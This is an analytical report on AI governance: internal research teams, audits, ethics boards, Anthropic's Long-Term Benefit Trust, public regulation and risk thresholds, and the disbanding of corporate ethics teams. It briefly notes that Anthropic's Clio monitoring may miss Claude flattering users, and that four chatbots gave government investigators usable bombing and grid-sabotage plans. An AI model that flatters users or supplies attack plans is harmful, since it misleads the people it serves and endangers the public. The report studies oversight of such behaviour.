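Small labelling errors can badly distort the results when a problem is uncommon. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are about self-harm. Claude correctly labels 95% of those, or 950, but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. It has labelled 10,940 conversations, fewer than one in eleven of them correctly, and the problem looks about eleven times as common as it is. Someone with permission to read a few dozen of the labelled conversations would soon notice the mistake, but an outsider who received only the total would not. This is a good argument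 for having skilled people inside the company, and also for letting someone from outside repeat their check.

Clio can share Claude's blind spots. If Claude does not recognise that it is flattering a user, its summary of the conversation may not mention flattery. The conversation may also leave out what a researcher most wants to know. A user who asks for help with a resignation letter may have found a better job or may be about to lose her home, and Clio cannot show which.

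Anthropic has since applied this method of analysing records to Claude Code, its programming tool, and to the service through which other companies use its models. Because the results are summaries, the company can share them with less risk to users. In a pilot, Anthropic gave outside researchers access to aggregate data on how people use Claude. They could use the data to study their own questions, but not to check whether a summary matched the conversation behind it.

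### Protecting researchers from their employer

The structural criticism of internal teams is that a company can influence anyone it pays. Defenders reply that many people are independent of whoever pays them. Governments pay judges but cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling, and tenure gives professors similar protection from their universities. This protection comes from rules about what the employer may do, so for any arrangement it makes sense to ask who can dismiss the researchers, cut their budget, or stop them publishing.

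By that standard, the Anthropic Institute has little formal protection. Its researchers are employees, so managers can normally dismiss them and set their budgets. The launch announcement and the agenda include promises to publish, but neither gives the staff a right to publish if managers object. The academics who studied pymetrics had a better guarantee, because the company had agreed in writing to give up any veto.

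The Institute's main protection is Clark. He told The Verge that he had "no concerns" about research funding, and few people at Anthropic could overrule him. But he also has a large financial interest in the company. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens that interest. A researcher whose findings Clark disliked would still have no obvious protection from him, and his successor might have less influence or less interest in the work.

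Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that safety research and similar activities belong inside the company because they have both public benefits and "for-profit value". This may make their funding more secure, since managers rarely cut work that earns money. It gives less assurance of funding for a study of job losses that would earn nothing. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, and it has put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. But it wholly owns the fund, so the money does not make anyone independent of the company.

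### Internal audit

An audit can give people inside a company a more formal way to challenge a product. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an audit in five stages. Take a tool that marks school essays:

- **Scoping.** The auditors find out what the tool is for, compare it with the company's ethical principles, and consider whom it might harm.
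- **Mapping.** They identify everyone involved in building the tool or affected by it, and interview the engineers about how they made it.
- **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the training data, the tests and the known limits of the model. Missing records are a finding in themselves.
- **Testing.** They try to make the tool fail, for example with good essays in unusual English, and rate how likely and how serious each failure is.
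- **Reflection.** They weigh the results against the principles, agree with the engineers on how to reduce the risks, and write a report that managers can use to decide on release.

An internal audit depends on access that outsiders seldom get, and it takes place early enough to prevent harm. But the auditors measure the tool against the company's own principles. If those principles don't mention teachers' jobs, the auditors could be thorough and still ignore the effect on those jobs. Raji and colleagues saw internal audits as one check among several, partly because the auditors share the interests of the organisation they audit.

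Schuett distinguishes this kind of audit from internal audit as a profession. The third of his three lines of defence is a permanent department that reports to a board committee of mostly non-executive directors. Those directors work part time and would otherwise rely mostly on the executives for information, so they need an ally inside the company. With good information, they can block a partnership or replace the chief executive.

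Under the internal audit profession's standards, the board appoints and removes the head of internal audit and approves the department's budget. This gives auditors far better protection than an ethics team usually has. But their reports go to the directors, who owe duties to the company and rarely publish the reports.

Some evidence suggests that internal audit helps. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. The survey was small and measured managers' impressions, but other research has found that internal audit helps to prevent and detect fraud. Critics in other industries, however, complain that internal auditors intervene too late or team up with the managers they should be watching. Schuett thinks this depends on who the auditors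 are and how the company sets up their work. Fraud is also easier to recognise than harm to society, because people disagree less about what counts as fraud.

Most big technology companies have internal audit departments, but Schuett says they often neglect the risks AI poses to society. He would add AI specialists to them. He also expects auditors to notice risks that no team is responsible for, or that two teams each believe the other is handling. Auditors could also keep a register of the ethics team's studies for the board, which would make it harder for a manager to bury an unwelcome result.

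### Ethics boards

An ethics board can range from an occasional discussion group to a body whose decisions bind the company. A committee of employees will usually be well informed, but senior managers can close it or remove its members. Managers have less control over a board of outsiders, but it is harder to keep informed because it may see only what the company decides to show it.

Meta took steps to make its Oversight Board independent. The board rules on whether particular posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Meta therefore cannot easily cut the budget or drop a member after a ruling it dislikes, and it has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. But the board has much less say over how the products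 are designed, and a company could make a board fully independent on a question that hardly affects profits.

Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board that could only advise. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project. Resigning put pressure on the company, but the members could do it only once, and it left Axon without a functioning ethics board. Google's short-lived council of 2019 was also purely advisory.

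The legal form of a board's powers also affects how easily they can be enforced. If a company agrees by contract to follow a board's decisions and then breaks that contract, a court will usually award compensation and seldom force the company to obey. Powers attached to a special class of shares, the form Anthropic chose, are easier to enforce because they are part of the company's constitution.

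### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate legal body with up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns a single share, which has almost no economic value but lets the Trust elect and remove most of the company's directors. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This objection is weaker for AI's effects on jobs, since Bernanke knows a great deal about unemployment.

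In 2026 the Trust could also ask for an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and the company gives it regular safety briefings. The power to approve reviewers is a useful safeguard because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. The Institute developed its research agenda with the Trust and expects its work to become important to the trustees' decisions. If that happens, its findings about society will reach trustees who don't profit when Anthropic's share price rises.

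The trustees' influence is mostly indirect. According to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They choose directors, who supervise the managers, but they can fail to use even that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that the Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one of them empty since May. That left it with three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

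Anthropic's managers cannot simply fire a trustee. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and Anthropic says they consult the company when they do. A trustee who displeases the others can therefore be replaced within a year.

It is harder to say who can overrule the Trust as a whole. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a large majority of stockholders as a check on the trustees. The required majority grows over time. In October 2026, loops could not find this mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, said that the Trust could block important decisions but that its rules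 were still undisclosed. Without those rules, outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had money for their own advisers.

Anthropic's preparations for selling shares to the public in November made the founders more powerful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees also receive shares that vote on a few limited questions. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This would protect the Trust from outside investors seeking quick profits, but not from the people who run Anthropic, who decide what the Institute publishes.

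According to the same filing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, so the illustrator who loses her income to AI cannot.

Suppose managers block an Institute study showing that Claude has put many young people out of work. The trustees may learn of it, because the Institute's work is supposed to reach them. They can advise the managers to publish, and they can write about the study in the Trust's two-page commentary at the end of the annual Public Benefit Report, although that report is the company's own document. Otherwise they can replace directors until the board replaces the chief executive, which is a drastic response to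 a dispute over one paper. A smaller power might be more useful. Anthropic could let the trustees see every study the Institute completes and let them publish any that the managers withhold.

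## The case for dividing the work, and for public authority over the result

Even if Anthropic's trustees could publish any study that managers withheld, the study would still cover only Anthropic's customers. A university economist could compare several companies, but only if they gave her their records. People who hold the third position conclude that neither employees nor outsiders alone can assess AI's effects on society. They would give each analysis to whoever can do it credibly, and many would leave the final judgement to a body that answers to the public.

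Other risky industries already divide the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States. The paper splits an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three. For devices that emit radio signals, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the firms. Public bodies tended to do more where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was expensive and where the information was sensitive. The paper did not measure how effective each system was, so it does not show whether governments chose well.

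### Five criteria

Companies often hold the data needed for an analysis. This is a reason to make them share the data, or let outsiders study it on site if it is too private to release. People also tend to treat it as a reason for the company to do the analysis itself, but that doesn't follow.

Conflicts of interest also matter, because a company may lose from an unfavourable finding, and so may an evaluator that depends on its business. These conflicts do less damage when other people can check the work, so Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, ask whether a public body would notice a faulty evaluation, and how soon. A company can reasonably run a bias test that any university could repeat in a week, but there is much less reason to rely on its word alone about why a private study of teenagers had favourable results.

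Some questions require a comparison of several companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies increasingly measure "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose that each release raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by 5% over the best model already available, and that everyone considers a 5% increase acceptable. After twenty releases the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times what it was at the start, although each increase was acceptable on its own. To notice the total increase, someone has to measure every company against the same fixed baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common limits so that outsiders can compare companies and governments can eventually enforce the limits.

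Secrecy can rule out otherwise suitable people. Thurnherr and colleagues would have government institutes develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information. For tests of whether a chatbot helps a novice use facts that are already public, they would pay outside researchers and perhaps also require companies to develop some. The category "biological weapons" is therefore too broad to assign to a single group. Secrecy also limits governments. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a government institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so governments would need to accept each other's results.

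Finally, some answers depend on values, such as whether cheap pictures for small businesses justify illustrators' lost income. Economists, the company's employees and the evaluators hired to assess its models have no special right to decide that.

### Eight analyses

Stein and colleagues and Thurnherr and colleagues wrote mainly about tests of models, so it takes some judgement to extend their reasoning to jobs or elections. Applied to eight analyses, the five criteria suggest this division:

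| Analysis | What the company must supply | Who should analyse it | Who should judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in outputs | Access to each version of the model, and notice of changes | Unaffiliated researchers; the company should repeat their tests before each release | Regulators and courts that enforce discrimination law |
| Dangerous capabilities | Unreleased models, including versions without safeguards, and technical help | Government institutes where the work needs secrets; the company and outside evaluators elsewhere | A safety regulator |
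| Energy use | Electricity, computing and location for each data centre | A statistics office or energy researchers, using one method for all companies | Energy regulators and elected governments |
| Data workers' conditions | Names of contractors, countries, tasks and pay | Labour inspectors, and researchers who interview workers away from their managers | Labour authorities where the workers live |
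| Employment | Summaries of the tasks for which people use AI | Statistics offices and academic economists | Elected governments |
| Mental health | Usage records, with users' consent where researchers link them to health data | Clinical researchers, with help from company staff | Health regulators |
| Elections and public debate | Records of political manipulation, and changes to how models answer political questions | Academics with differing politics, comparing several companies | Courts and independent electoral commissions for breaches of the law; voters for the rest |
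| Concentration of power | Ownership, large contracts, and terms of access to the strongest models | Competition authorities and academics | Courts and legislatures |

Unaffiliated researchers can measure bias well because they mostly need access only to the product. But *Frontier AI Auditing* found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment, so companies have to repeat the tests themselves between outside studies. Wage data alone would leave out much about the conditions of data workers, who label training examples and review disturbing content. A non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that people without technical training need ways to turn their experiences into evidence. Workers are also more likely to tell a researcher about unpaid overtime if their manager isn't present.

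In most rows of the table, the company loses from unfavorable findings, but in the elections row a government can lose too. A ruling party that won with the help of AI-written propaganda has an incentive to find the propaganda harmless. The table therefore assigns breaches of electoral law to courts and independent commissions, and gives no official the job of deciding which political opinions a chatbot should encourage.

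Employment and mental health are the hardest areas to assess, because the companies' records contain conversations, while the effects appear in people's wages and health.

### Energy use

The electricity needed to train a model is easy to estimate for someone who has the figures:

electricity = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × overhead

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that draw an average of one kilowatt each for 90 days, and the overhead for cooling and other data centre equipment adds 20%. The training uses about 26 million kilowatt-hours. If the local grid runs mostly on hydroelectric or nuclear power and emits 0.05 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the emissions come to about 1,300 tonnes. On a grid that burns a lot of coal and emits 0.7 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, they come to about 18,000 tonnes.

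An outsider who knows only that the company has released a new model cannot calculate either number. She needs to know how many chips ran, for how long and where. A developer that rents its computing may not know all of this itself, so a duty to report would have to cover data centre owners as well.

Companies can report more than they do, since Reuel and colleagues found that they gave more detail before late 2023. But publishing a large figure brings bad press, which companies that publish nothing usually avoid. Even honest figures can mislead if companies count differently. One may include only the final training run, while another adds its failed experiments and a year of answering users' questions, and the second would look worse because it was more thorough. A statistics office could set one method for all companies.

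Some secrecy is reasonable, because competitors could multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran to work out how much computing went into a model, which may be valuable to them. Reuel and colleagues suggest public infrastructure through which companies could report computing or energy use securely. A statistics office could collect the details in confidence and publish the totals, as it does with other business surveys.

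The company should still measure how much electricity its model uses, because its engineers are the people who can reduce it. But they can't say whether the model is worth the electricity. If a new data centre raises household bills in the surrounding county, the people who pay may never use the product. Energy regulators already decide how to share such costs, and residents can vote out the local politicians who approve the buildings.

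### Concentration of power

If a few companies supply the AI that hospitals, banks, newspapers and ministries depend on, the companies' managers gain power over all of these institutions. Some of them worry about this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

Testing a model reveals very little about this kind of power. An analyst would want to know who owns the company, which customers could not easily leave, who supplies its chips, and who gets to use its strongest models first. The company has documents covering most of this, but they are not enough to measure how concentrated the market is. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares and so requires figures for the whole market. Four companies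 with 25% each give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200.

The index can also miss important forms of power. Four equal companies may all depend on one chip maker, or a company with few customers may run the software that decides who receives welfare payments. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar on "automatic authorities", automated systems that substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. A search engine can have this authority over a small business without selling it anything. The work needs both academics, who may be better than competition lawyers at studying such influence, and competition authorities, which can demand confidential contracts that academics would never see.

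A company is an especially poor judge of its own power. If it concludes that its power is harmless, people will distrust the conclusion, and if it concludes that its power is harmful, it has to propose giving some of it up. A government may also have mixed motives, because it may depend on the same company for defence or want to use the company's power itself. Courts and legislatures, as well as the ministers who sign the contracts, should therefore judge the result.

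Public authorities would face a difficult choice even with perfect information. Stein and colleagues note that when few companies build advanced AI, fewer audits are needed, so a public body can do more of them itself. Breaking up the largest companies might therefore reduce their power over customers and governments but leave inspectors with, say, twenty developers to watch instead of four. How much corporate power a society should tolerate to make supervision easier is a political question.

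### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

People who agree on all eight rows may still disagree about the last column. Some would let companies and the evaluators they choose decide how much risk is acceptable, while others think only bodies answerable to the public should decide.

Older industries have explicit limits on how much risk is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the limit for aviation. The chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also describes the British rules for nuclear plants. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators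 must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. For example, a company may promise extra safeguards once a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Such a threshold describes what the model can do, but not how likely an attack is or how many people might die, so the public can't tell how much risk the company has accepted on its behalf. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies implicitly decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model.

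There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice with companies, at least for now. They know what their systems can do and can change a limit as soon as they learn something new. Estimates of the risk from AI are also so unreliable that a precise legal limit might only encourage companies to produce low estimates. Caution also means giving up some of AI's benefits. A company that refuses every risky request will refuse the nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid giving one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for the freedom to use it as they choose, a remark that Austin (2026) quotes critically in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*.

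Altman's argument works best for risks that users take themselves. An adult who follows a chatbot's advice about a mountain hike at least chose to ask, but a family that loses power after an AI-assisted attack on the grid may never have used a chatbot. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that trade for everyone else. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025), and he called for regulation.

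Lazar goes further in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), asking on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology at all. On this view, a company that consulted the public about its safety limits would still have skipped the earlier question of whether people want the system built. Some companies have not even consulted the public about limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on this point because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable.

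Outside evaluators add expertise and some independence, although *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would not call a consultant's audit external if the company pays for it. But expertise doesn't give evaluators the authority to decide whether to release a model, because people who agree on its risks and benefits can still disagree about whether to release it. Suppose every evaluator agrees that releasing a model would add a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. Suppose they also agree that the model would speed up medical research enough to save two lives a year. Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths would release it. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or who minds that the victims and the patients are different people, might refuse.

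Koessler and colleagues try to combine the two views. They want companies to start setting explicit limits on risk now, use those limits to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds while risk estimates remain poor. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for managers to decide later that a risk is acceptable because the product is exciting. But Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to set the limits. The plan's weakness is that companies have little reason to hurry. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found capability thresholds far more common than limits on the risk itself.

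*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the decision on where to set limits "cannot be left to industry actors alone". It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. That supports taking the decision away from companies, but a third party could be a private standards body, and the survey covered experts rather than the public. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. The poll shows demand for limits, but not where they should be set.

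The argument from consent also challenges the authority of national governments. An American regulator answers to American voters, but people in Kenya may face the same risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford but a poorer one would find catastrophic. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes letting a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of both companies and national governments, set the pace of AI development. Her proposal takes consent more seriously than relying on a national regulator does. But governments would still have to enforce the assembly's decisions, and those with the largest AI companies would have the most reason to refuse.

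### Objections to public authority

AI develops faster than governments act. Thurnherr and colleagues mention bureaucratic inertia and say that in an emergency, whichever capable developer is quickest, which may well be a company, should create the test. The former US diplomat Karen Kornbluh supports public control but thinks its present form is too slow, as the title of her *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) suggests. However, a limit on harm need not change with every new model. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure comes from a 1988 document and has outlasted several generations of aircraft. Koessler and colleagues similarly say that regulators can set the acceptable risk and let companies find ways to meet it. A regulator could also let a company's own limit apply until the official one is ready.

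Regulators may lack the expertise to tell whether a company has met the limit. Koessler and colleagues accept that checking would take a lot of effort and that regulators might have to make their own estimates. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff, which they suggest could be funded partly by fees on the industry. They also propose joint teams of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior company staff.

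But companies lack expertise too. They know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and which targets are weak, so neither can estimate the risk well alone. Some useful tests also need little special access. Kornbluh describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office pretended to be planning attacks. Four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid, and each plan took less than 12 hours.

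Political pressure is a more serious problem. According to Kornbluh, the US government's AI testing centre has been renamed twice and is still part of the Commerce Department, under a member of the president's cabinet. A president can press such a centre to find models safe in order to speed up AI development, or to find a disliked company's models dangerous. Fixed terms for its leaders and a budget set several years ahead would help. So would funding several outside evaluators, since Thurnherr and colleagues warn against letting a government institute become a "single point of failure". But all of these protections need the legislature's support, and some legislatures don't want an independent regulator.

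*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that governments can also judge risk badly. It accuses AI technologists of deciding how much risk is acceptable without democratic deliberation, but also describes a growing militarism in American AI policy, which could lead officials to put the state's interests above the safety of individuals. Public authority in the full sense therefore requires open argument and a way to challenge what officials decide.

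The regulator may also come to serve the companies it supervises, a problem known as regulatory capture. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objected that Amodei was asking for the kind of regulation that Anthropic could afford. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making the audit more demanding as models become more capable, so that a small company with a modest model pays little. The journalist David Sirota (2026) argues that technology companies have bought enough political power to have new safeguards vetoed whatever the public wants, although he adds that liability laws have limited risk before. Liability also lets an injured person go to court without waiting for a regulator to act.

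One developer who spoke to Reuel and colleagues suggested that governments work with technical experts who do not necessarily come from companies. That would make regulatory capture less likely but expertise harder to find, because many of the best-qualified people work for the companies. A regulator could hire some of them and forbid them to work on their former employer's products or to return to the industry for a few years, though it would have to pay them well.

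If a company completely captured its regulator, it would decide for itself what risk is acceptable, as it usually does now. The public would be somewhat worse off than it is today, because official approval would make the decision look independent and make it harder to challenge. But a regulator that has to publish its evidence and reasons gives journalists, rival companies and courts a chance to notice the capture. Companies seldom explain their own decisions that fully.

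## Do internal teams keep their independence and influence?

Even a regulator with wide powers would get much of its evidence from people the companies pay. The public can rely on these people only if they have the independence to reach and report conclusions their managers dislike. They also need the influence to get products changed. A team can have one without the other. One researcher might write whatever she likes without affecting any launch, while another regularly fixes problems but never dares to ask whether the company should build the product at all.

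### What ethics staff told interviewers

Much of the evidence about daily life on these teams comes from interviews. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked on machine learning without focusing on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

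Ali and colleagues describe what they found as decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and what it does. Sometimes people don't follow a policy. A head teacher, for example, may announce a new way of teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it. In other cases everyone follows the policy, but it fails to achieve its purpose. Every product team at a company might fill in a form about fairness without making any product fairer. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is prone to this second problem, partly because the results are hard to measure.

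Engineers and product managers were mostly friendly, and many said they were happy to help. Problems arose when a recommendation might delay a launch, because the companies rewarded launches. Ethics staff also struggled to show results in companies that relied on metrics, since prevented harms cannot be counted. With little formal authority, they had to persuade colleagues one at a time, and frequent reorganisations then separated them from the people they had persuaded. Anyone who objected to a product took a personal risk. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics is supposed to help protect.

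The study relies on interviews with a small group. Many people refused an interview because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the worst cases may be missing, but people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. An ethicist whose manager rejected her advice may blame her lack of power even if the advice was poor. The study shows how decoupling can happen, but not how common it is.

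Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies within the previous three years. They found more signs of progress, as ethics staff had often made their work routine by adding steps to the release process, standardising documents and building reusable tools for engineers. One tactic, which earlier researchers had called "piggybacking", was to add ethics questions to a privacy review that every product already had to pass.

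Ethics staff found it harder to get a product changed. They did best when they could say that a change would satisfy a regulator or improve the product's quality. If a chatbot misunderstands Scottish users, they can report a fault and the engineers will probably fix it, but they have no fault to report if the chatbot works perfectly and puts Scottish call centre staff out of work. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", which leaves little room for moral questions beyond compliance or quality. Their interviewees also struggled to convince colleagues of speculative harm. Many societal risks are both speculative and unrelated to quality, so internal teams probably have least influence over the effects that this report is mainly about.

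The experience of corporate privacy teams suggests that procedures don't guarantee influence. Privacy staff began with little power and later gained senior posts, internal audits and their own engineers. But the legal scholar Ari Waldman, whom Ahlawat and colleagues cite, argues that companies limited privacy staff's contact with product teams and ended up with a lot of paperwork and weak protection.

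Review boards may work better when they are part of a process staff already have to follow. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 technical contributors at companies, universities, government bodies and nonprofits, and considered such boards among the more effective forms of internal governance. Support from leaders and a connection to existing rules mattered most, and financial pressure was the greatest obstacle.

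All three studies describe the years up to 2024 and are now partly out of date, because AI companies have since grown enormously and face more laws. These laws should strengthen the compliance argument that worked for Ahlawat's interviewees, and the growth in compliance jobs that Donig reported is consistent with that. They would be less help to staff whose concerns no law covers.

### Closures and departures since 2019

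Opposition to Google's external ethics council in 2019 came largely from Google's own employees. Thousands signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended in that environment.

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, executives asked her to retract the paper or remove the names of all its Google authors. Gebru replied with conditions for staying. Her managers treated the reply as an ultimatum and told her they had accepted her resignation, but she says she never offered to resign. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. He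 later apologised to staff for how Google had handled her exit.

Gebru and Mitchell had both helped design the five-stage internal audit that Raji and colleagues published earlier that year. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had broken its security rules. It also put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021) described this in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* as an attempt to stabilise the teams. Samy Bengio, a manager whom the Ethical AI team saw as an ally, resigned in April. In BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, a Google spokesman said that hundreds of people there worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in a year. But even a large team can lack the freedom to publish work its managers dislike, which was the issue in Gebru's dispute.

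Over the next few years Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all broke up well-known teams. The companies usually said the work would continue elsewhere in-house, often closer to the products. Critics, including 波波夫 (2026), expected independent review to suffer. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists") is a commentary from the research institute of Tencent, which competes with American AI companies.

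| Date | Change | Company's explanation | Objection or aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team | It had more people working on responsible AI in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI | Former members said they had shown designers how to apply the Office's principles |
| November 2023 | Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI products | Staff would be closer to the development of its main products | Ethics review became a rubber stamp, according to 波波夫 |
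| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people | It would integrate the work across its research | Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI | It supported the decision of the team's leader, Miles Brundage, to do policy research elsewhere | Brundage wanted fewer limits on what he could publish |
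| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, which promoted its mission to staff and the public | It was a routine reorganisation | The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left that summer |

Leike's complaint was about influence. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time, but he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Brundage cared more about independence, which he could gain by leaving, though he would lose access to unreleased models.

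### Google's responsibility staff move again

Google has moved its ethics staff repeatedly. In 2022 it moved Responsible Innovation, a small team that checked projects against the company's AI principles, into the compliance unit of its global affairs division, saying this would centralise governance across its products. Some of the team feared they would spend more time protecting Google and less preventing harm to consumers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Wired article. The team carried out more than 500 reviews in a year. But by early 2024 it had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to OODA Loop's summary of the same article. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

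Later in 2024 Google moved other responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted these teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the changes would make it clearer who was responsible for what, and that Google was investing more in testing by its central Trust and Safety team.

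In late August 2026, news broke that about 90 of DeepMind's responsibility staff would move in early September to global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy. These staff tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some feared that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and would no longer know which research questions to ask. They also worried about their independence and, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), about their ability to identify cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

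Google replied that it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" and said this would strengthen their ability to make its models and products safe. That may be true, since someone who studies lonely chatbot users could learn a lot from a colleague who handles complaints about Gemini. But if Pichai was right in 2024 that responsibility staff work better near the people who build the models, moving 90 of them out of DeepMind has a drawback, and Google did not explain why the benefit outweighed it.

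The conflict with lobbying would be greatest in research on Gemini's users. Suppose a researcher finds that lonely teenagers become more isolated after months of talking to Gemini, while others in her division are lobbying against a bill to restrict chatbots for teenagers. The head of the division would be responsible for both the research and the lobbying. He could delay her paper without lying, by asking for more analyses until the vote was over.

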